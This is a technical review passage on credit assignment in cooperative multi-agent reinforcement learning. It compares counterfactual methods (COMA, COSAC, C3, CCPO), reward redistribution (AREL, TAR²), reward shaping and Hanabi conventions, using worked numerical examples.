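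The second term, the baseline, is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.617 in the example, so the counterfactual advantage of a hint is 0.9 − 0.617 = +0.283. This advantage is entirely indirect, since the hint itself scores nothing. The advantage of a pass is −0.283.

The partner's credit follows from the same formula, with the first player's action now among the earlier ones:

| What happened | First player's credit | Partner's credit | Sum |
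|---|---|---|---|
| Hint, then the matching card | +0.283 | +0.1 | +0.383 |
| Hint, then a wrong card | +0.283 | −0.9 | −0.617 |
| Pass, then the matching card | −0.283 | +0.667 | +0.383 |
| Pass, then a wrong card | −0.283 | −0.333 | −0.617 |

A partner who guesses right after a pass gets most of the credit, while a partner who follows a hint gets little, because the team was already likely to score. The credits in each row add up to the team's score minus 0.617, its expected score before anyone moved. A round sum would instead credit both players with 1 whenever the team scored.

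An action's advantage depends on how the current partner responds to it. If the partner ignores hints, a hint brings no more reward than a pass, so counterfactual credit can strengthen a convention that has begun to work but gives players no reason to start one.

### A critic for every move

Foerster and colleagues proposed counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, in which a centralised critic estimates the value Q of the state s and the joint action. The advantage of agent k's action is

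A_k = Q(s, a_k, others' actions) − Σ π_k(a′) Q(s, a′, others' actions)

This formula looks like the aristocrat utility, but Q estimates the return from this move to the end of the game. It holds the others' actions fixed only at the current move, so later replies can vary with agent k's choice. In a turn-based game, the others can only pass at the current move, and the formula reduces to the ordinary advantage of one action over the policy's average. With an accurate critic, the hint's advantage is 0.9 − 0.617 = 0.283. The hint's credit is zero again only if a program treats the whole round as one joint action, because the partner's card is then held fixed.

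Aristocrat utilities caused problems for value-learning methods because the utility and the agent's policy depend on each other. COMA avoids this because it trains the policy directly, and its baseline does not change the average policy update. Amato describes COMA as computing the difference reward from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment.

COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each action of agent k. With five agents and 20 actions each, it needs only 20 outputs, while a critic with one output for every joint action would need 3.2 million, which is impractical. One pass through the network gives all the critic values needed to compute the baseline.

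The team must train this critic, and the credit is only as accurate as the critic's estimates. Suppose the partner has just learned to follow hints, but the critic still estimates a hint's value at 0.4. The baseline is then 0.367 and the hint's credit is +0.033, about an eighth of the correct figure. The critic's input must also include what the players remember. Foerster and colleagues wrote the critic as a function of the state, which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls incorrect; the corrected version uses the histories.

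Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on StarCraft combat tasks, where all the agents act at once and can react to one another only at later steps. COMA beat other actor-critic methods on average, and its best agents performed nearly as well as controllers that saw the full state.

### Updating the agents one at a time

Because the agents' advantages add up to the team's advantage, a program can improve the team one agent at a time. HAPPO, a 2022 variant of PPO, uses this decomposition to update the agents in sequence, each given the new policies of the agents already updated. This order applies only to training, and the agents may still act simultaneously.

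The old policies generated the whole team's batch of games. If the first player's update then raises its hint probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the batch contains too few hints for training the partner. HAPPO corrects this by weighting each sample with an importance-sampling ratio for every agent it has already updated. In this example, the ratio is 1.2 for games with a hint and 0.8 for games with a pass.

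In a long chain these ratios multiply. If nine earlier agents each moved a probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the average squared weight for the tenth agent would be 1.04⁹, or about 1.4. If they moved it to 0.8, it would be 1.36⁹, or about 16. The noise in the estimate can therefore grow exponentially with the number of agents already updated. Deshmukh and colleagues designed COSAC to work without these weights or a learned critic.

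### COSAC step by step

COSAC targets an advantage that accounts for later agents' responses to an action. Deshmukh and colleagues call the underlying quantity the sequential aristocrat utility, which is the team's reward minus the reward expected given what the agent had seen before acting. They prove that, among all baselines that depend only on earlier actions, this expected reward gives the smallest mean squared credit after averaging over the later agents' randomness.

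One training iteration goes as follows, with the hint example worked through for a fixed deal of the cards:

1. The team plays a batch of games with its current policies, and the program records every action and the team's reward.
2. The program fits the reward as a sum of one number per agent and action, using ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients. For the fixed deal, a perfect fit gives 0 to the hint and the pass, 1 to the partner's matching card and 0 to its other cards.
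3. The program computes the direct effect of the agent's action, which is the action's fitted number minus the average over the agent's policy. For the hint, this is 0 − 0 = 0.
4. The program samples replies from the later agents' policies and looks up their fitted numbers. After a hint, these average 0.9. Over the first player's usual mix of hints and passes, they average 0.617. The difference, the indirect effect, is +0.283.
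5. The program updates this agent's policy with the sum of the two effects, then moves on to the next agent in the order of play.

The numbers for earlier agents appear in both averages and cancel, so the program doesn't have to estimate them. The replies in step 4 are called "fictitious" because the program uses only their fitted reward and never checks their real one. It can also reuse the replies it samples after agent k's action as the baseline for agent k + 1, since both start from the same recorded actions.

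COSAC needs no importance weights because it trains agents in the order they play. When it trains an agent, that agent and all later ones still have the policies that produced the batch, so the sampled replies are current. The recorded openings, however, are slightly out of date. In the example, half of the openings in the partner's training batch are hints, although the first player now hints 60 per cent of the time.

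The additive fit resembles value decomposition applied to the reward, and it has a similar weakness. Deshmukh and colleagues show that the credit has no error when the fit is exact. Otherwise, part of the error grows with how strongly the agent's action changes the later agents' behaviour. A poor fit therefore most distorts the credit for actions such as a hint that the partner follows closely.

The hint example uses a fixed deal because the program fits a sum of separate numbers. If it pooled games with different deals, the card that scores would depend on which card the hint pointed at, and a sum cannot represent that dependence. All the partner's cards would get the same fitted number, so the partner would get no credit for choosing the right one. The hint would still get a credit of about +0.283, because its fitted number would be 0.567 above that of a pass, but all of that credit would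 count as a direct effect.

A fit with a coefficient for every pair of actions can represent such interactions. Deshmukh and colleagues tested one on a game in which two agents each choose one of four numbers, and the second sees the first one's choice. The team gets +1 if both numbers are odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. Adding the pair coefficients raised the share of the reward's variation that the fit explained on new games from 18 to 64 per cent. The training shortfall, measured as normalised regret, fell from 0.144 to 0.084, compared with 0.104 when both agents received the same credit. When the reward really was a sum, however, the extra coefficients raised the regret from 0.160 to 0.183. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 1,920 for 16 agents with four actions each.

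### COSAC's results

Deshmukh and colleagues first used a sequential bandit, a one-round game in which each agent sees the earlier agents' actions, picks one of four actions, and the team receives a single reward. They know the reward function, so they can compute the exact credit and measure each method's error. They compared COSAC with three methods:

- MA-GRPO gives every agent the same credit, based on the team's reward.
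- HA-GRPO also starts from the team's reward, but adds weights like those of HAPPO.
- C3 re-runs the team to find out what an alternative action would have earned.

With 16 agents and 16 games per batch, COSAC's mean squared credit error was about 30 times lower than MA-GRPO's, 46 times lower than HA-GRPO's and half that of C3. This test used a purely additive reward, which COSAC's model fits best. With four agents and interactions as strong as the individual effects, COSAC's error was 0.92 and C3's was 1.76.

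Better credit brought a smaller gain in learning. The table gives the mean normalised regret (lower is better) when every method had the same budget of reward evaluations:

| Team size | MA-GRPO | HA-GRPO | C3 | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.244 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.179 | 0.263 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.253 | 0.273 | 0.102 |

COSAC's regret is 18 per cent below MA-GRPO's with ten agents, but higher with two. Shared credit gives the right signal on average, so better credit only removes noise, and with two agents there is little noise to remove. HA-GRPO's regret doubles between two and ten agents, as expected from the growth of its weights. HA-GRPO is a variant of HAPPO without a critic, which Deshmukh and colleagues built for the comparison, so these figures don't show how HAPPO itself would perform.

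Deshmukh and colleagues ran the ablation most relevant to hints. They removed the indirect effect and varied how strongly each agent tended to copy the previous action. Without that tendency, the version with only direct effects did as well as the full method or slightly better. When copying was nearly certain, the full method did clearly better. Sampling replies therefore helps only when later agents respond to earlier ones.

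They then trained four copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, to answer multiple-choice science questions from the ARC dataset in turn. Each copy could read the question and all the earlier agents' reasoning. Each training run repeated one of ten questions for 25 iterations. Training regret is one minus the average reward over the run, so it measures how fast the team learned that question, not how well it would answer new ones. When the reward depended on the team agreeing on the right answer, COSAC's average reward was 0.721 and that of MA-GRPO, the best alternative, was 0.663, so COSAC's regret was 17 per cent lower. When the reward was the share of agents that answered correctly, MA-GRPO averaged 0.922 and COSAC 0.903, a difference within the error bars.

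The second test was a coding pipeline with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser, each a copy of Qwen3-1.7B. Unit tests scored only the final program. Because free text has no fixed list of actions, COSAC used a small language encoder to convert each output into a vector and grouped similar outputs. It then fitted the reward to these groups and to pairs of groups. On ten tasks from MBPP, a set of Python exercises, with three runs each, COSAC had 61 per cent lower training regret than MA-GRPO, the only baseline.

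That figure comes largely from one task, which accounts for 81 per cent of the improvement in average reward. Without that task, the reduction is 24 per cent, with four wins, two ties and four losses. The p-value for the difference in average reward is 0.051, and both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of the 30 runs. The bandit results are stronger evidence that the credit is accurate, while the language-model tests suggest that it can speed up learning.

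### Running the alternative for real

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced C3, a method for language-model teams that replaces the fitted reward with actual runs. To credit a message, the program goes back to the point where the agent wrote it and samples several alternative messages from the same policy. It then lets the rest of the team continue from each alternative several times. The credit of an alternative is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives.

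In the hint example with two alternatives, suppose one of them is a hint. The other is also a hint half of the time, and the average difference is then 0. Otherwise it is a pass, and the average difference is 0.9 − 1/3 = 0.567. The mean of the two cases is 0.283, the correct advantage. Any single estimate is noisy. With four continuations per alternative, the measured difference between a hint and a pass has a standard deviation of about 0.28, about half the true difference.

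The credit is right on average only if the program can restore everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues call this the condition that the trace is the state, because the record of all messages in their teams contains everything the agents read. The condition fails if an agent keeps an unrecorded memory or acts on an outside system that the program cannot reset.

C3 ranked alternatives more accurately than a learned critic, a small language encoder trained on 400 decision points to predict the reward of each alternative. The reference ranking came from 16 fresh continuations per alternative. The rank correlation with this reference, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.69 for C3 with four continuations and 0.29 for the critic. Two independent references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the limit of what the test can measure. The critic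 still did worse than C3 when trained on four times as much data. These results are evidence against critics trained on a small set of messages (1,600 in the main comparison), but weaker evidence against critics in games such as Hanabi, where they can learn from billions of moves.

C3 also becomes less useful where a message matters little. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives for the team's opening message in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The noise grew, but the main change was that the alternatives hardly differed in value. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and its wording has little effect on how well the later agents do.

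The training used two agents based on Qwen3-4B, a Reasoner that writes a plan and an Actor that solves the problem. With messages limited to 512 tokens, C3 reached 82.8 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, averaged over five runs. Shared credit reached 74.5 per cent, and MAPPO, which uses a centralised critic, reached 69.3. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained model scored 88.5 per cent and C3 raised this to 89.5. Much of the gain under the shorter limit may therefore come from the agents learning to finish within it.

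C3 also used 37 per cent fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the longer setting. For each problem, it writes two plans and four solutions for each plan, which makes ten messages in total, whereas eight complete runs take 16.

That saving is compatible with the comparison by Deshmukh and colleagues, in which C3 learned slowest, because the two groups counted different resources. Deshmukh and colleagues limited the number of reward evaluations, so on the science questions C3 started from two team runs per iteration while the other methods had eight. But checking a multiple-choice answer takes almost no computation, whereas generating text takes a lot. With COSAC's settings for that task, the team writes 32 real messages per iteration and the sampled continuations add 192 more. C3's extra runs are the greater burden when each reward needs a human judge or a physical robot.

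### Removing an agent

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler comparison. In its method, CCPO, a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. The Solver also answers once without seeing the Thinker's message, and the Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the Solver's reward for answering alone. Without the Solver there would be no answer, so the Solver's reward instead combines the team's score with its solo score, with more weight on the team's score if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

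In the hint example, removing the first player leaves a partner who guesses. A hint then gets an average credit of 0.9 − 1/3 = 0.567, and a pass gets 0. The gap is still 0.567, so the player learns the same preference, but both credits are 0.283 too high. Chen and colleagues make the same point about language models, where deleting a message shifts the credit of every alternative by the same amount. The shift matters if a program compares credit across agents or decisions. In 150 cases from a three-agent team, they found that its average size was 0.20 where the message influenced the answer and the alternatives differed in value, and about 0.135 in the other cases.

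The solo answer also depends on chance. Comparing one game with a hint to one game without the first player gives a credit with a standard deviation of 0.56, versus 0.30 for the team's reward minus its average. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo reward reduces noise only if it is close enough to the best possible baseline, and they do not assume that it always is.

CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than shared credit on MATH500 for four base models trained with the optimiser GRPO. These are single runs on 500 problems, where sampling error alone is about two points. CCPO also used more computation. With another optimiser, GSPO, CCPO scored lower than shared credit for one of two models, at 84.4 against 87.0. Removing the Thinker from trained teams lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Solvers were using its messages.

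The methods compare as follows for a hint in the example:

| Method | Average credit | Source of error | Extra work in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward minus its average | +0.283 | One random reply | None |
| Partner's reply held fixed | 0 | The comparison itself | Finding the reward of each alternative |
| COMA, one critic value per move | +0.283 | The critic's estimates | Training the critic |
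| COSAC | +0.283 | The fitted reward | Sampling replies |
| C3 | +0.283 | Few continuations | Running and scoring each alternative |
| CCPO | +0.567 | One random reply with the hint and one without | Running and scoring the team without the agent |

### From language pipelines to hidden cards

The language-model teams differ from a Hanabi team in what the agents know. Each agent in the ARC team reads the question and everything written before it. The Actor in Chen and colleagues' main experiment reads the problem and the Reasoner's plan, and the Solver in CCPO reads the problem and the Thinker's reasoning. An earlier agent can help by reasoning well, but it rarely knows a fact that later agents cannot look up. It writes in plain language, so the team needs no convention to interpret the message. A Hanabi hint gives the receiver information it can't see for itself, and often relies on a convention.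 Chen and colleagues also studied one team whose two solvers work in parallel without seeing each other's text, but they measured only the reliability of its credit and did not train it.

Most of these agents also act once. COSAC's theory covers a single pass through the team, with one reward at the end and no state that changes between moves. Deshmukh and colleagues leave longer interactions to future work. The closest case to turn-taking over several rounds is a team in which the Reasoner and Actor alternate twice. Chen and colleagues did not train that team either. Its opening message had a reliability of 0.46, between the values for two agents acting once each and for a three-agent chain.

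Each method would need different changes for Hanabi. COSAC's additive fit would have to handle a different deal in every game and cards whose value depends on the stacks. Its baseline also assumes an agent sees all earlier actions, whereas a Hanabi player's history contains the actions but not the player's own cards. CCPO has no obvious equivalent in Hanabi, because players cannot pass, and removing a player changes who sees which cards and whose turn comes next.

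C3 would fit the rules best, because a simulator can save the deck, the hands and the players' memories and restart from any move. All the alternatives would be tried on the same deal, so much of the luck of the deal would cancel out. The obstacle is the length of the game. With four alternatives for every move and four continuations of each, all played to the end, the program would have to simulate about 28,000 extra moves to assign credit in one 60-move game.

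## Rewards that arrive more than a round later

A round sum includes rewards only up to the agent's next turn. In a two-player Hanabi game, suppose player 0 hints at the partner's red 4 at move 0. The partner must wait for the red 3, and plays the 4 at move 5. Player 0 acts at moves 0, 2 and 4, so its sums are R(1) + R(2), R(3) + R(4) and R(5) + R(6). The point for the red 4 is R(6), in the third sum. The hint can receive credit for it only through the value estimates at moves 2 and 4.

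### How many games the credit takes

Suppose the agents store values in a table that starts at 0, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 per round, and that they repeat the same six moves in every game and score nothing else. In the first game, only the value of player 0's action at move 4 rises, to 0.1. In the second game, the value of its action at move 2 rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. The hint's value first rises in the third game, to 0.0008, and approaches 0.81 with more games.

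If the reward falls K sums after the hint's own, the hint's value stays at 0 for K games. After n games it has reached a fraction of its final level equal to the probability of at least K + 1 successes in n trials that each succeed with probability α. It therefore takes about (K + 2/3)/α games to get halfway:

| When the reward arrives | First game that raises the hint's value | Games to half the final level | Player 0's updates by then | Final value |
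|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the hint's own sum | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| One sum later | 2 | 17 | 34 | 0.9 |
| Two sums later | 3 | 27 | 81 | 0.81 |
| Eleven sums later | 12 | 117 | 1,404 | 0.31 |

The last row describes a five-player game of 60 moves, 12 per player, in which the team receives its score only at the end. Updating each stored game from its last move to its first would save only 11 of the 117 games.

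These are best cases, because in real games the deals and the moves between the hint and the point vary. A longer n-step return or a λ-return reaches further back, but it also includes more noise from other moves. Researchers have also tried moving the reward closer to the action and making the action last longer.

### Spreading a late reward over earlier moves

Reward redistribution trains a model to divide a late team reward among earlier moves. The agents then learn from the smaller rewards the model assigns.

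Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022) explain in *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* why agents learn so little from a single reward at the end. With γ = 1, every step of a game has the same return, so agents can't tell from the return which steps mattered. The simplest remedy, a method called IRCR, divides the reward equally among the steps. If a team scores 18 points in 60 moves, each move gets 0.3. Each move is now rewarded immediately, but a useless discard gets as much as a decisive hint.

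The method of Xiao and colleagues, AREL, learns unequal parts. It relies on attention, an operation whose output is a weighted average of its inputs, with weights that a network learns to compute. It works as follows:

1. A network converts each agent's observation at each step into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. For each agent separately, temporal attention combines the embedding for step t with those for earlier steps. A mask excludes everything after t.
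3. At each step, agent attention combines the results for the different agents. The program can repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. A shared network processes each agent's result, the program adds up the outputs, and another network turns the total into one predicted reward for that step.
5. The agents train on the predicted rewards with an ordinary multi-agent algorithm such as QMIX.

Because of the addition in step 4, swapping two identical agents does not change the prediction. For example, if two agents must press two buttons to open a door, the prediction is the same whichever agent stands at each button. Xiao and colleagues tested AREL on three tasks with moving particles and three StarCraft combat scenarios. It learned faster than three earlier redistribution methods and achieved higher rewards in the particle tasks and higher win rates in StarCraft.

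AREL assigns one reward per step to the whole team, and leaves the training algorithm to work out which agent earned it. TAR², short for temporal-agent reward redistribution, also divides each step's reward among the agents. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced it in December 2024, and Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, developed it further. Agent i's reward at step t is

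r(i, t) = w_agent(i, t) · w_time(t) · R

where R is the team's return for the game. The time weights add up to 1 over the game, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step. If the return is 20, a step has 5 per cent of the time weight and an agent has 40 per cent of that step, then the agent receives 0.4.

The 2025 version computes the weights as follows:

1. The team plays, and the program stores each game with its return.
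2. The model embeds every agent's observation and action at every step and passes them through three blocks of temporal and agent attention. The agent attention approximates each agent's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over the possible subteams it could join.
3. The model also receives an embedding of the final observations and actions, so its weights can depend on how the game ended.
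4. The program trains the model with the loss below.
5. It rescales the model's predictions into positive shares that add up to 1 and multiplies them by the actual return.
6. Each agent trains on its own rewards with multi-agent PPO.

The loss is

( R − Σ r̂(i, t) )² + λ · (error in predicting each agent's action)

where r̂(i, t) is the model's prediction before rescaling and λ is a constant that weights the second term. This term trains the model to infer from the embeddings what each agent did, which helps it keep apart situations that different actions produced.

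The first term penalises only a wrong total. In the three-card game, a model that assigns the whole point to the partner's play fits the data as well as one that assigns part of it to the hint, because the model can take the hint into account when it evaluates the play. Any credit assigned to the hint therefore depends on how the network happens to divide the total.

### Whether TAR² keeps the best policy

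Kapoor and colleagues claim that agents trained on the redistributed rewards still learn a policy that is optimal for the original reward. The argument uses potential-based reward shaping, an older method for adding rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state, and the learner receives an extra reward for moving from state s to state s′:

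F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a game of N moves, nearly all the terms cancel, and the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The starting state s_0 does not depend on what the agents do, so if Φ is 0 at the end of every game, the extra rewards shift the return of every policy by the same amount.

In the three-card game with γ = 1, let Φ be 0.5 after a hint at the matching card and 0 everywhere else. The hint then earns 0.5 immediately, the partner's correct play earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a wrong play earns 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The game's total reward is still 1 for a correct play and 0 for a wrong one.

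Devlin and Kudenko, in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the proofs from one agent to several. With several agents, shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A potential that favours hints may help a team discover them sooner, but the equilibrium in which no agent gives hints or acts on them still exists.

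With shaping, the potential at the end of a game can change which ending the agent prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for the first ending and 1,000γ for the second, so it chooses the second whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ shows that setting the potential to 0 wherever a game stops removes the problem, and that without this condition shaping can also create new equilibria in a game with several agents.

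The proof for TAR² sets γ = 1 and defines agent i's potential at step t as the final return multiplied by the total weight the agent has received so far. The redistributed reward is the change in this potential from one step to the next. But at the end of the game the potential equals the agent's whole share of the return, which differs from game to game and is usually not 0, so the proof does not meet Grześ's condition.

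In the three-card game, suppose the partner always follows hints, the model gives 30 per cent of the point to the hint and 70 per cent to the play, and a waiting player gets nothing. If player 0 hints, the team scores 1 and player 0 receives 0.3. If player 0 plays a card blind, the team scores 1/3 on average and player 0 receives all of it, which is more than 0.3. A player who maximises its own redistributed reward will therefore play blind, although hinting scores three times as much for the team.

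Kapoor and colleagues' theorem adds the redistributed reward to the original one, but their pseudocode computes each agent's return from the redistributed reward alone, as in this example. Adding the original reward makes the error less likely but does not rule it out. With both rewards, hinting is worth 1.3 times the team's chance of scoring, and guessing is worth 2/3. If the partner turns 45 per cent of hints into points, hinting is worth 0.585 and guessing 0.667, so player 0 still guesses, although a hint is better for the team.

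The same example also contradicts the claim that the redistributed rewards change only the size of each agent's policy update and not its direction. The proof multiplies each game's return by the agent's share, a factor between 0 and 1. This would preserve the direction if the share were the same in every game. Here it is 0.3 after a hint and 1 after a guess, and the update pushes player 0 away from hinting.

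The proof also assumes no discounting (γ = 1), but the experiments used γ = 0.99 in games of up to 100 steps. With that discount, a point earned at the hundredth step is worth 0.37 from the first step, and moving it to the first step makes it worth 1. Redistribution can therefore change the ranking of two policies even if every agent receives the full team reward.

Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in a revised version, retitled *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that earlier methods preserve the optimal policy only if their model predicts the return accurately, whereas TAR² preserves it regardless of the model's accuracy, because a fixed normalisation step makes the rewards add up to the team reward whatever the network outputs. Normalisation does guarantee the total, but a correct total is not enough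 to preserve the optimal policy, since the shares of 0.3 and 0.7 in the example above already add up to 1.

The problem arises when the reward is divided among agents who each maximise only their own part. *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (She, Gupta and Kochenderfer) also gives a simple example in which individual and shared redistributed rewards lead to different policies. If the model instead spreads the reward only over time and gives every agent the full amount at each step, each agent's total for the game equals the team's return when γ = 1, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

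### Tests of TAR²

The 2024 paper tested TAR² on a single task, a StarCraft-style battle between five marines that the agents controlled and six that the game controlled. The simulator normally rewards damage and kills as they happen, up to a total of 20. The researchers withheld these rewards and gave the team the total at the end of the battle. With both independent and multi-agent PPO, TAR² did better than AREL, equal division and the undivided final reward. The original step-by-step reward did better than TAR².

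The 2025 paper used three battles of this kind and three short football scenarios, such as three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper. All methods trained with multi-agent PPO, for up to 30,000 games of at most 100 steps. The baselines were equal division, AREL, a version of AREL that assigns rewards to individual agents, and STAS, an earlier method that also divides the reward over time and agents. TAR² reached the highest returns on all six tasks. STAS generally came next, equal division stopped improving early, and AREL's performance collapsed on one of the football tasks.

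In football, TAR² matched or beat even agents that received the game's rewards immediately. When Kapoor and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, learning was slower and more variable without the action-prediction task, performance dropped significantly without the final outcome as an input, and performance fluctuated widely without normalisation. They report all these results as learning curves of the returns, with no table of scores or win rates, so the size of the gains is hard to state.

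These results are compatible with the counterexample, because earlier and more specific feedback can help a team learn faster even if it slightly changes the best policy. This is especially true in tasks where most of the credit belongs to the agent that dealt the damage or took the shot. A game that depends on hints would be a much harder test of such feedback.

### Redistribution when one agent moves at a time

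AREL and TAR² were tested only on tasks with simultaneous moves. In a turn-based game, only one player acts at each step, so the agent weights don't need to divide that step's reward. The program has to exclude the waiting players from the normalisation, or part of each reward will go to players who could only pass.

It is safer to treat the spread-out rewards as new shared rewards and add them up over each round. Giving each share only to the player who moved would repeat the mistake of counting only the points scored on one's own turns. In the red 4 example, suppose the model assigns 0.4 of the point to the hint and 0.6 to the play. The hint's round sum is then 0.4, and its value rises to 0.04 in the first game instead of reaching 0.0008 in the third. The rest of the credit still comes through bootstrapping. The hint's final value becomes 0.4 + 0.81 × 0.6 ≈ 0.89 instead of 0.81, because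 0.4 of the point is no longer discounted.

Hanabi also gives the model more information than the tests above did. The game awards each point on a particular move, and combining the points into one total at the end, as those experiments did, would discard that timing. A model for Hanabi could instead spread each point only over the moves that came before it. During training, it could also take every player's cards as input, which would let it detect whether a hint pointed at a useful card.

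In such a game, conditioning on the final outcome gives a good hint a share of 0 if the partner wastes it and the team scores nothing. The hint's average reward therefore still depends on the partner's mistakes. Some counterfactual methods reduce this noise by averaging over several possible replies.

### Actions that last several moves

The other remedy is to shorten the chain of decisions with options, also called macro-actions. An option consists of the situations in which it can start, the policy it follows, and a rule for when it ends. For example, a robot's option for driving around a boulder might run an obstacle-avoidance program until the robot is past it.

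A macro-action that lasts D steps has the same target as an own-turn transition of that length, except that the agent bootstraps from the best macro-action it can choose next. If the 12 decisions in the 60-move game were grouped into macro-actions of three turns each, the chain would have four links, and the first decision would receive half its credit for the final score after 37 games instead of 117. But the credit goes to the macro-action as a whole, so the agent does not learn which of the moves in it was useful.

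When several agents use macro-actions, they finish at different times. Suppose robot 0 finishes after three steps and robot 1 after five, and the team scores at the fourth step. The point falls within robot 1's first macro-action but robot 0's second. Independent learners can handle this with the same running totals they need when the order of play changes. A joint value function is harder to train because there may be no step at which all the agents choose together. One possibility is to end the team's transition whenever any agent finishes and record the others as continuing their macro-actions.

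Bredell and colleagues also point out that agents choosing macro-actions at different times make the environment less stable for one another, and that if agents must choose at the same time, those that finish early have to wait, especially when the next macro-action requires cooperation. They add that long commitments would suit Hanabi badly, because a player who had committed to their next three turns could not react to a new hint.

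### Artificial conventions

In their 2024 paper, which they have since revised, Bredell and colleagues propose artificial conventions as an alternative. A convention is a sequence of steps that different players carry out, and each player decides on its own turn whether to take the next step. Formally, convention k is a list

c_k = ⟨ m_k, λ¹, π¹, λ², π², …, λ^m, π^m ⟩

with m_k steps, which the exponents abbreviate to m. For each step, the condition λ states which observations make it available, and the rule π translates it into an ordinary game action.

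The "finesse", a convention among experienced Hanabi players, works well as an illustration. The red stack is empty, player 1's newest card is the red 1 and player 2 holds the red 2. A three-step version would run like this:

1. Player 0 sees both cards, which makes the first step available. It chooses that step, and the rule turns it into a hint at player 2's red 2.
2. Player 1 sees that the hint points at a card that cannot be played yet. The most sensible explanation is that player 1 itself holds the missing red 1, so a new action becomes available: "subscribe" to the convention by playing its newest card.
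3. Player 2 sees the red 1 on the stack and completes the convention by playing the red 2.

The players do not announce which convention they are using, so they have to recognise it from what they observe. Any player can abandon it or start a better one, whereas a macro-action's fixed policy controls every step until the macro-action ends. Because each step of a convention is a single move, the Dec-POMDP keeps its form and nobody has to wait for a teammate to finish.

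The method changes the actions but not the reward. For every action, Bredell and colleagues credit the player with the sum of rewards over the round and bootstrap from that player's next turn. In the finesse, player 0's sum is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so its hint receives both points directly. If player 2 kept the red 2 for another round, the hint would again get credit for that point only through value estimates.

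Convention steps probably help mainly by making the right replies much easier to find. If three players each choose at random among 20 legal actions, their chance of completing a particular finesse is one in 8,000. If each chooses among four available convention steps, the chance is one in 64, and the hinter sees its hint succeed often enough to learn the hint's value.

Sometimes no convention step is available, so Bredell and colleagues let the agents choose from ordinary actions as well. In Small Hanabi, agents with both did only slightly worse than agents with conventions alone. Keeping the ordinary actions also lets the agents represent any policy they could before, which a fixed list of conventions alone does not.

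In full Hanabi, they added conventions to multi-agent Rainbow, which greatly shortened training at every team size and raised final scores with three, four and five players. They present the method as an alternative to systems such as the action decoder, which needed at least 40 processor cores and two high-end graphics cards. But Rainbow had scored far below the later methods, so a large improvement over it does not imply a record score.

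The agents also played well with partners from other training runs. Ordinary self-play produces conventions that vary from run to run, but these agents all learned to use the same list, which Bredell and colleagues took from human players. Agents from different runs therefore differed only in how they chose among the listed conventions. The approach requires someone to write down good conventions beforehand, though Bredell and colleagues hope that agents will eventually learn to define their own.
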